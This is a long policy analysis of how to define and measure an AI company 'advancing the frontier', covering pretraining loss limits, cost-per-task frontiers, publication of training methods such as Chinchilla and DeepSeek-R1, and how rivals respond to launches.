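Choosing which version of a model to test can be hard. According to Lab Index's *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft followed pretraining with "mid-training" on text heavy in science, mathematics and code, then began reinforcement learning. Mid-training would probably lower the model's loss on a test of code. If a limit applied, a company would prefer to report the version from before that stage.

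A limit gives companies other reasons to want a high loss. A developer could leave code out of pretraining and add it later, or make the model less confident in every prediction. Lowering confidence raises the loss without changing which token is most likely. An inspector with access to the model's probabilities could reverse this change fairly easily, but an outsider who saw only the published loss would not notice it.

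Contamination has the opposite effect. When test text gets into the training data, the model's loss is misleadingly low, so an honest company might appear to have crossed a limit it had not reached. Under a rule against leading, a rival's contaminated model would loosen the rule for everyone else, as inflated benchmark scores do. A shared test increases this risk, because several companies need access to text that stayed private when only OpenAI used it. An independent inspector could keep the text secret and run the test, but companies would have to give the inspector access to base models they don't usually release.

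### Margins near the floor

The loss can't reach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For example, a programmer might reasonably choose any of several names for the same variable. Pachocki acknowledges that the lowest achievable loss is unknown, and he expects small reductions to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach it.

This makes it difficult to set a margin, δ. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would be the same size. If the floor is 0.60, the first step removed about a fifth of the avoidable error and the second would remove half. If the floor is 0.40, the shares are about 14 and 22 per cent. A fixed margin therefore becomes more generous over time, but nobody can say by how much without knowing the floor.

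### How other developers and METR responded

Two METR staff members welcomed the figures, in comments that thezvi quotes. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for tracking progress and setting limits, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Her colleague, who writes as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing the frontier. But he thought it much better than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. Neither of them addresses the problem of reasoning models, so their support makes most sense for perplexity as a measure of pretraining.

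Microsoft was the first other developer to publish a comparable figure. In a post that thezvi reproduces, Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman announced that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He considered the numbers directly comparable because Microsoft used the test with OpenAI's permission and has the same tokenizer. He called this a special case and suggested that other laboratories might need to use different test data and measure in bits per byte.

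This appears to be the model that Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) called MAI-Base-2 in October. Microsoft had finished pretraining it but was still working on post-training, so the figure compares base models and doesn't show how good the finished product will be. If Microsoft's measurement is accurate, the figure is enough to judge pretraining. OpenAI already had a model at about 0.76, so MAI-2 Base did not advance the private frontier by this measure.

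Anthropic has said it prefers evaluations of capabilities, but thezvi complained that it had not named a concrete alternative. He called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their pretraining losses too. He also saw a legal obstacle for Anthropic, which had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. Investors might ask why a figure published now was missing from the share sale documents, and might challenge the choices behind it.

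According to thezvi, the change in loss between one company's successive models matters most at first, even if nobody can yet compare companies. That change would show whether Anthropic's pretraining had sped up as OpenAI's had, but not which company was ahead, so a rule against leading would still need a common test.

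## Cheaper, faster and easier-to-use products

A product can change what people do with AI without beating any model's score. A company might sell an existing level of capability for a fifth of the price, run it several times as fast, or put it on a web page that anyone can use. None of this advances the frontier if the frontier is simply the highest capability any model has reached. Cost enters the general form only if the comparison group leaves out models that cost more to use. If k(m) is the cost of having model m do a given set of tasks, then m advances the frontier at its own cost if

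**c(m) > max { c(r) : r in R(t) and k(r) ≤ k(m) } + δ**

The cost version of the rule treats the frontier as a curve showing the best score available at each cost. Suppose one model scores 155 at $10 a task and another scores 148 at $2. A new model that scores 155 at $2 only ties the highest score, so the ordinary rule permits it. The cost version compares the new model only with models that cost $2 a task or less, so it leads by seven points.

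*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) drew such a curve from real prices. It is a Pareto frontier like the one across several capabilities, but with cost in place of one of the scores. On GPQA Diamond in November 2025, open-weight models made up much of the cheap and middle parts of the curve, while closed models were mostly at the expensive end, where the scores are highest.

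### What a lower price buys

If a model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time and the user can check the answer, cutting the price to a fifth lets the user make five attempts for the price of one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A user with a fixed budget then solves more than three times as many problems with the same model.

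Repeated attempts by one model often aren't independent, because whatever caused the first failure may well cause the next. GPT-5's consistent failures on some of METR's tasks fit this pattern. Suppose the 20 per cent is an average, with the model never solving 60 per cent of the problems and solving each of the others half the time. Five attempts at each problem would then raise the success rate to only 39 per cent. If the model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the others, extra attempts add nothing.

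Checking can fail too. If the check also accepts one wrong answer in ten, a user who makes five independent attempts and takes the first accepted answer gets a right one 58 per cent of the time and a wrong one 23 per cent. Some tasks also allow only one attempt, such as a break-in that alerts the victim when it fails.

Speed is worth most on work that can't be split into parallel attempts. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that OpenAI planned a version of the model that generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard one. If a research project spends half its time generating tokens and the other half running experiments, generating tokens at eight times the speed would make the whole project about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic charges double for the fast mode of Claude Opus 5.5, so a rule based only on cost would not count the faster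 mode as an advance.

### Tokens and tasks

Companies publish prices per token, but a model with cheaper tokens can cost more to use if it needs more of them. *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes a small private test of matching audio recordings to printed text. Claude Opus 5's output tokens cost $12.50 per million and GPT-5.6 Sol's cost $15, but Opus 5 cost 21 per cent more than Sol per unit of work at its cheapest setting and 80 per cent more at high effort. The testers had refined the prompt on Sol, which may have helped it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks buyers want to know "the price per task", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. He was defending a model with expensive tokens, but a cost rule should measure the price per task.

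Even the price per task varies, because customers can choose how much effort a model uses. Each model therefore has its own curve of performance against price, and two models' curves can cross.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the model performs at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 "on most work" and costs 40 per cent less to run than Opus 5. Opus 5.5 is also 60 per cent cheaper per token than Fable 5.1.

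The 40 per cent saving is larger than the cut in token prices. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that input and output tokens became 20 per cent cheaper, at $4 and $20 per million, and that Anthropic attributes the rest of the saving to the model using fewer tokens. A quarter fewer tokens would be enough to explain this, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. But Anthropic also cut the price of cache reads, in which the model reuses text it has already processed, by 60 per cent. A customer who had spent half their bill on cache reads would save 40 per cent without using fewer tokens. *Claude Opus 5.5* (Digital Matters, 2026) finds that the saving holds at default effort, but that the new model costs more at maximum effort.

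Opus 5.5 is cheaper, but Anthropic also calls it "the new leading model". It scored 1,846 on GDPval-AA, a test of work in 44 occupations, against 1,735 for Fable 5.1, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*. It also took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index.

GPT-6.1 Sol is a clearer example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that the model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price: $2 and $10 per million tokens, compared with Astra's $10 and $50. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives OpenAI's results by task.

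| Test | Sol's score compared with Astra's | Sol's cost compared with Astra's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | Equal | About a fifth |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 2.1 points lower | About a seventh per task |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Lower; Astra leads with 68.1 per cent | $5.47 per task against $23.80 |

On these figures, Sol sets no record on any of the three tests, but it greatly improves what a customer with a small budget can get. OpenAI launched it just after shelving the stronger GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Releasing Sol instead of Astra would be the better choice under a rule about top scores, but Sol would also be objectionable under a rule about cost.

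### How fast prices fall

Researchers agree that prices are falling quickly but disagree widely about the rate.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a given benchmark score | About three years to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
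| Du | Price per token within tiers of the market | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold |

The last row converts the half-lives in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), which are 1.10 years for cheap models and 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. The result is probably so low because the models within a tier improve over time, so it doesn't track the price of a fixed capability.

The other two estimates do hold capability fixed. Epoch AI found the cheapest model above a given score at each date and fitted a trend to the prices. It left out reasoning models, which use so many tokens that their price per token is misleading. Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT FutureTech, multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so they could include reasoning models. They think that including these models, using a larger sample and covering a later period help explain the gap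 between the two estimates.

The later period probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Epoch found that prices fell faster after January 2024, with a median of 200-fold a year when it dropped the earlier data. Token use is a more plausible explanation, although when Epoch checked six of its trends against the full cost of evaluation, the largest difference was 400-fold against 200-fold. The disagreement is also smaller for the most capable models. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

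Their estimates have wide error bars. The price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For SWE-bench Verified, the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may have risen. The estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year still seems the better guide for a cost rule, because people pay for finished tasks and now use reasoning models for many of them. At those rates, the price of a capability falls to a tenth of its original level in 12 to 17 months, compared with about seven months at Epoch's median rate.

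Meanwhile, the best available score has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the leading model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. For example, if computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Some records may therefore come mostly from higher spending. Among models on the GPQA Diamond cost curve, scores improved about half as fast when cost was held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a gain requiring far more computation is a smaller practical advance than it looks from the score. But adjusting for cost made no difference when they looked only at the seven models that set records, so the evidence is weak. A record-setting model that is expensive to run can also be dangerous if people who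 want to misuse it can afford to.

### ChatGPT and ease of use

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. To build it, OpenAI took a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training early that year and trained it further on conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. This made the model better at answering follow-up questions, admitting mistakes and declining some requests. OpenAI had already used a very similar method for InstructGPT, an earlier line of models, and developers could already pay to use other GPT-3.5 models.

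ChatGPT's interface was a larger change for most people. They could type an ordinary question on a web page, read the answer and ask for a correction, without writing code or designing a prompt. OpenAI's chief executive reported a million users within five days of its release, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In Epoch AI's data, the price then fell from $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in November 2022 to $2 for the slightly better GPT-3.5 Turbo the following March.

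Few releases did more than ChatGPT to start the commercial race, and it alarmed Google, but a rule based on top scores would hardly have counted it as an advance. One could try to measure ease of use by testing what ordinary people achieve with a product. If experts can get a model to complete 60 per cent of a set of tasks and beginners only 20 per cent, an interface that raises the beginners to 50 per cent is an advance for them but not for the experts. Such a test would need many participants, and its result would depend on who they were and how much practice they had. It also probably wouldn't have predicted how many people would want to use ChatGPT.

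### How sales pay for training

Revenue from a popular product can help advance the frontier later by funding the next model. Suppose a company sells 100 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million and spends $4 per million on serving them. It has $600 million left for training and everything else. It then finds a way to serve the same model for 80 cents per million tokens and cuts the price to $2, which leaves $1.20 per million. To have $600 million left again, it must sell five times as many tokens. If it sells ten times as many, it has $1.2 billion left, but if it sells only three times as many, it has $360 million.

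Growth in usage also takes up chips. If a company serves ten times as many tokens, and each takes a fifth of the computation, it still needs twice as much computation. That leaves less for training unless the company buys more chips. Investors may pay for those chips even before a product is profitable, because they can see how many people use it. ChatGPT earned nothing directly from its first users, but it gave OpenAI a large audience to sell subscriptions to.

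A rule that counted this effect would apply to any successful business, including one whose model trails every rival's. Limiting what the company may spend on frontier training would address the problem more directly.

### Whether spreading a capability is an advance

One argument against counting cheaper products as frontier advances is that "frontier" means what the most capable model can do. If GPT-6.1 Sol does nothing that Astra couldn't already do, it doesn't advance the frontier. Rich companies and governments could already afford Astra, so Sol mostly helps people with less money, including students and independent safety researchers. On this view, restricting cheap models would do little about superintelligence and would preserve the advantage of those who already have the best models.

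That argument is fairly strong for single tasks but weak for work that uses a model at large scale. Chips are limited, so a lab that can run five times as many research agents on the same hardware may build its next model sooner, even if each agent is no more capable. Misuse also depends partly on how many people can afford to attempt it and how often.

Cheap models may also be less reliable. In OpenAI's stress test of safety in computer use, Sol failed 4.3 per cent of the time and Astra 2.4 per cent. Sol costs about a seventh as much per computer-use task as Astra, so the same spending would lead to about 12 times as many failures if those rates held in ordinary use, which a stress test can't show. The number of failures depends on the number of runs as well as the failure rate.

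"Advancing the frontier" is a clearer term if it refers only to new capability and wider access is treated as a separate source of risk. Someone worried mainly about misuse may care more about access than about who has the most capable model.

### What a cost rule would forbid

If the margin were zero, the cost rule would forbid almost any product worth launching, because customers have little reason to buy a model that is no better than what they can already get for the same money. GPT-6.1 Sol would break the rule on at least one test, since Business Today reports that it beat Opus 5.5 on GDP.pdf, which tests work with complex documents, at less than half the cost per task. Opus 5.5 would probably break the rule too, because its strongest rival, Astra, cost two and a half times as much per token and would be excluded from the comparison if its cost per task were also that much higher.

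Allowing a margin on price would help only a little. If a company were allowed to undercut the best existing price for a given capability by up to half, the industry would reach that limit about every four or five months at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found.

A company could also easily get around the rule by raising its prices. Anthropic could have charged $10 and $50 for Opus 5.5, the same as Astra. Astra would then have counted in the comparison, and it was more likely than not the better model on the ECI. Anthropic would have complied with the rule by charging customers more, and might have had more money left for training. Using the company's computing cost instead of its price would prevent this, but outsiders can't easily see that cost for closed models.

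A narrower rule could cover only dangerous capabilities and account for the safeguards on the released product. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that Anthropic found the new model's biology and hacking abilities comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5.1, its most heavily safeguarded system, and launched the new model with the same protections as Fable 5.1. The lower price gave most customers cheaper programming, but it also gave them cheaper help with cyberattacks or biological weapons if those protections fail.

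## Publishing training methods and findings

A company can help a rival build and release the most capable model by publishing a better way to train models. A rule based on the company's own scores, compute, loss or prices would not count that publication as an advance.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defined capabilities research as work that makes AI systems generally better at any sort of task, including work that makes language models more efficient or improves reinforcement learning. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not "publish this kind of work" because it did not wish to speed up progress.

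The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, but the essay doesn't list any. The policy also doesn't cover two other categories of research. "Alignment science" studies whether models are really aligned and how well safety methods work. "Alignment capabilities" covers new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. That category includes training on people's ratings of answers, the technique behind ChatGPT, so the policy allowed Anthropic to publish improvements to one of the most commercially important training methods of the time.

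### What a rival gains from a paper

One can measure a paper's effect by comparing the frontier with and without it:

**Δ(t) = max { c(r) : r built by date t with the paper } − max { c(r) : r built by date t without it }**

Suppose a paper publishes a training method, and the best model in September scores 160 but would have scored 157 without the paper. The paper has then moved the frontier by three points (Δ = 3). By the following March, the difference might have shrunk to one point, because other researchers might have found the method anyway. A paper that only lifts weaker developers from 140 to 148 helps them catch up but doesn't move the frontier. Δ is always an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the paper.

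Publications can help a rival in several ways.

- A method gives the rival steps to follow.
- A measurement, such as how performance changes with model size, helps it spend its compute better.
- A negative result saves it from running experiments that would fail.
- A bare announcement of a score shows that a result is possible, without showing how to get it.

Results alone may be worth more than they seem. In a forum discussion of Anthropic's essay, one commenter argued that knowing something is possible is usually most of the secret, because there is often an obvious way to attempt it. The commenter accepted that other results depend on a clever trick, in which case a leaked score would only lead perhaps hundreds of smart people to look for it. Measurements can also reveal a company's position, as Pachocki conceded when he published OpenAI's loss figures.

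### The transformer

Before 2017, a common design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Google researchers published an alternative that year, the transformer, in which each token draws directly on other tokens. The model calculates a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for every token. The weight that token i gives to token j is

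**wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)**

Here d is the number of components in each query and key vector, and the sum runs over all the tokens that token i can draw on. The output for token i is the average of the value vectors with these weights. If q·k/√d is 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, their weights are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The calculation for one token doesn't depend on the previous token's result, so chips can process a long training text in parallel. OpenAI adopted the design for its GPT models, whose name stands for "generative pre-trained transformer".

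The benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers seems to grow with compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of each type. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers improved compute efficiency by a factor of 352.

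That is a very long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the gain at only 3-fold to 46-fold. But if the benefit does grow with scale, experiments at the time of publication would have greatly understated the paper's eventual effect, and a rule based on immediate results might have cleared the most important paper of the decade.

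### The Chinchilla results

Chinchilla is a clearer example of influence through a paper alone, because DeepMind published the findings but did not release the model. The findings are about how to split a fixed compute budget, C, between model size (N parameters) and training data (D tokens). Since C is about 6ND, a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens.

An OpenAI paper from 2020 had recommended spending most of any increase on size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. One of their three methods fitted the equation

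**L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

- E is the loss that remains even with perfect prediction.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little training text.

The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. When α and β are nearly equal, raising N and D at nearly the same rate reduces the total with the least compute.

From this, developers derived a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the compute formula gives C = 120N², so the best model size is N = √(C/120). DeepMind had used 5.76×10^23 FLOP to train an earlier model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. For that budget, the rule gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, more than seven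 points above Gopher, and cost less to run because it was a quarter of the size.

Anyone with enough chips could apply this finding with a simple calculation. The chip company Cerebras used the rule to train models, and *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) presents evidence that 20 tokens per parameter is also nearly optimal on a different collection of text. These models were too small to advance the frontier, so they show only that other companies could easily adopt the method. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the new split gives a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. They assume that developers had followed the old rule and then switched to the new one, which is unclear for many models.

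Hoffmann and colleagues also warned developers against the expensive mistake of training large models on too little data, as Microsoft and Nvidia had done with a model of 530 billion parameters trained on only 270 billion tokens. The 2020 paper's advice on size may therefore have slowed the field, even as its main finding, that more compute predictably improves models, encouraged developers to spend more. Anthropic credits several of its founders with that finding and says it helped justify training GPT-3.

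Developers haven't kept to the 20-to-1 ratio itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it minimises training loss only for a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because each answer then costs less to generate. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the rule suggests, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

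### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published something closer to a complete recipe in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they trained a base model to reason at length by reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each question. A program rewards answers that are correct and in the required format, without judging the reasoning. Training then makes the better answers more likely, using a score called the advantage:

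**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)**

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 answers. Suppose four answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, none is better than average and the question provides no signal. An older method, PPO, usually needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, needs no such model because it compares the answers with one another.

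During this training, the first version of the model improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek also published the learning rate, the number of steps and other settings that rivals would otherwise have had to find by trial and error.

R1 was roughly level with the public frontier. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. A rule against advancing the frontier would probably have permitted the model if it allowed a reasonable margin, but the R1 paper gave companies with stronger base models a tested way to improve them. DeepSeek also released the model's weights, so it is hard to separate the paper's influence from the model's.

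The paper also described failed approaches. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises why DeepSeek abandoned two approaches. Rewarding each step of an answer failed partly because it is hard to define a step and judge whether it is correct. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations, failed partly because the model that guides the search is hard to train.

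A rival could save time by skipping both, but it might also give up on them too early. *DeepSearch* (2025), a later paper by other researchers, built tree search into the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It reports shorter and more reliable reasoning than a comparable model's in six selected examples. This is weak evidence about models as large as R1, but it suggests that tree search may be useful in some settings.

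### What secrecy bought OpenAI

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 without publishing its training method. The Pragmatic Engineer noted that o1 also did not show users its reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. At its recent rate, the ECI rises about five points in that time.

The delay that secrecy caused is the 130 days DeepSeek took minus the time it would have taken if OpenAI had published its method. If DeepSeek would have needed 60 days to apply a published method, secrecy delayed it by only 70 days.

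The starting date is also debatable. DeepSeek had published GRPO in early 2024, so it was working on reinforcement learning for mathematics well before o1-preview appeared. The version of o1 that R1 roughly matched dated from 17 December, only 34 days before R1. DeepSeek may also have distilled OpenAI's models. A US official cited by Fortune (2025) accused it of doing so but gave no details of the evidence.

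A precise figure for this case would not show how long secrecy usually delays copying. People remember R1 because DeepSeek succeeded quickly. An average of the known cases would leave out secret methods that nobody has copied yet, so it would make secrecy look less effective than it is.

The delay also depends on what a rival needs besides the idea. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won’t Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer* points out that the Soviet Union obtained details of the atomic bomb's design before the first American test but still took four years to build one. A rival can use a mathematical breakthrough almost as soon as it learns of it. Training methods fall somewhere between, because a rival still needs chips, data and engineers.

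### Arguments for disclosure

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had helped start the evaluation project that became METR, argued in 2023 for sharing more information about what language models can do. He meant test tasks, results, and descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses, as well as small improvements to agents that were hard to separate from the evaluations.

His main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A developer might protect a model's weights poorly because it doesn't realise what a thief could do with them, and governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous abilities. Researchers inside the companies already know much of this, so outsiders gain the most from publication. His self-described "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

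He also thought that faster progress on agents might do little net harm. He guessed that if disclosure brings progress forward by one day now, it delays later progress by about half a day, because researchers will already have made the easy improvements. He valued a day when AI is very powerful at about two days now, so the effects cancel (−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0). He was sympathetic to estimates of the later delay from 0 to 0.9 days, which would make the net result anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days.

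Later events have weakened part of this argument. Christiano hoped that developers would make agents safer by building them from steps that people could follow. A critic replied that companies would instead train whole systems by reinforcement learning on complicated tasks. R1's first version was trained with no constraint on its reasoning, which is closer to the critic's forecast. But the critic agreed that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and that conclusion doesn't depend on how companies build agents.

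The argument for publishing training recipes is much weaker. A government that learns that a model can break into computer networks knows what to prepare for. Knowing the model's learning rate helps the government very little, but it may help a rival developer a lot.

### Arguments for withholding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly. He expected AI to become extraordinarily powerful and thought it made no sense to give such technology away. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reports his remarks and a new Google policy of holding back papers until the company has used the findings in its products. One of Google's concerns was that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

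After DeepSeek released R1, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended openness by saying that DeepSeek had built on other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. He is probably right about the history, but someone worried about racing could cite it as a reason to publish less.

Secrecy has also become normal. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) observed that companies no longer generally disclosed how they trained their newest models. *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (News, 2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index found the most advanced models to be the least transparent. A company that cares only about profit now has good reason to keep its methods secret, so Anthropic's silence about its own is weak evidence of restraint.

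### Evaluation tools, interpretability and efficiency

An evaluation tool can also serve as training material. Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute. A public test suite with automatic grading supplies the first two, so a company that publishes one for hacking may help others train models that are better at it. Publishing only the results and a few sample tasks would give outsiders most of the warning about what models can do, while giving rivals much less to train on.

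However, companies can use the same reason to hide bad news. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic want to control what outside evaluators publish, to protect trade secrets. The information they consider secret often overlaps with evidence of risk. OpenAI removed non-public data from a report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said the edits did not change their main conclusions.

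Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, falls under alignment science, so Anthropic's policy allows the company to publish the findings. *Core views* mentions that the company discovered a mechanism behind much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The discovery helps safety researchers understand what a model is doing, but an engineer could also use it to check whether a new architecture will learn the same way. Most findings of this kind probably help capabilities far less than a recipe like R1's, because they explain something that models already do. Under a sensible policy, the company would publish them unless it had already used them to make a model more capable.

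Efficiency results count as capabilities work under Anthropic's definition, but many are too small to matter much on their own. In small models, Gundlach and colleagues found that most single changes cut the compute needed by less than half. The gains also overlap. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. A company could still publish one negligible improvement after another, just as it could take a series of leads that each fall within the margin, so a rule would have to count their combined effect.

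Efficiency papers can help academics and safety researchers who have little compute, which is a good reason to publish methods that work equally well at every scale. That reason doesn't apply to a method that helps only in very large training runs, since almost no one except the frontier companies can use it.

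## Effects on how fast competitors advance

Many people who object to a company's taking the lead care less about the lead itself than about what rivals do in response. One definition addresses that worry directly and ignores the score of the company's own model. Under it, an action advances the frontier if other developers reach a given capability earlier than they would have without it. The action can be a launch, a demonstration, a funding round or even the founding of a company. In symbols,

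**A = T₀(K) − T₁(K)**

- K is a level of capability.
- T₁(K) is the date on which others reach K if the company acts.
- T₀(K) is the date on which they reach K if it doesn't.
- A is the time by which the action brings that date forward.

The action counts as an advance if A exceeds a margin, now measured in days. Suppose a company launches a chatbot that scores 150 when its best rival scores 155. The chatbot wins so many customers that the rival speeds up its work and reaches 160 in September instead of December. The company has advanced the frontier by three months, even though its own model is inferior. Launching a chatbot that scored 158 would not count if it left every rival's plans unchanged.

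Nobody can observe both dates. If the company acts, people eventually see T₁ and have to guess T₀. If it holds back, they eventually see T₀ and have to guess how much sooner its rivals would have arrived if it had acted.

The word "others" could also mean either the first other developer to reach K or each other developer separately. An action that helps only the developers in tenth and eleventh place advances the frontier on the second reading but not on the first.

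Counterfactual definitions also have a problem when two companies do the same thing. Suppose they launch similar products in the same week, and either launch alone would have alarmed a third company into starting a crash programme. The programme would have started after only one launch, so A is zero for both companies, although together they may have brought the third company's next model forward by six months. A rule would have to judge such launches jointly.

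### How one company speeds up another

A company that fears losing customers to a competitor can move staff and computers to another project within days. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) describes a memo that Altman sent about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. He delayed other work, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, and promised a new reasoning model the following week. GPT-5.2 Pro came out on 11 December. But Altman wrote that the promised model already beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, so OpenAI had probably done most of the training before the memo. Gemini 3 may have led OpenAI to release the model sooner, but it can hardly have made the model much more capable.

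Investment responds more slowly. The journalist Karen Hao concluded in her book on OpenAI that other companies and investors, even in Silicon Valley, did not fully commit to scaling until after ChatGPT was released. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for the technology without clearly explaining what it was for. Investors can also react to a new model by selling. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after DeepSeek released R1, probably because a model that seemed cheap to train made expensive chips look less necessary.

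A breakthrough can also show other laboratories that an approach is worth trying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release using limited public information. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a technical demonstration may not be enough to convince the people who control budgets. By Hao's account, GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models in 2020, while researchers at Google and Meta failed to persuade their leaders to do the same.

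Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas does much to close a tenfold gap in compute, partly because the leaders copy the followers too. This is a good argument about who will lead, but it matters less for how fast competitors advance, because an idea that helps every developer equally still lets each of them reach a given capability sooner, even though the gaps between them stay the same.

Staff carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo there arguing for larger language models. DeepMind shifted resources only after GPT-3 appeared, so the memo's own effect is unknown. Researchers move in both directions, and a departure may slow the old employer as much as it helps the new one.

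### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is unusually well documented. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported that management had declared a "code red" and that Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to new AI products. In January 2023, Deccan Herald carried a New York Times report that Google's founders had returned to review its AI strategy and that the company planned to unveil more than 20 products that year. Google launched a test version of its own chatbot on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT came out (Fortune, 2023).

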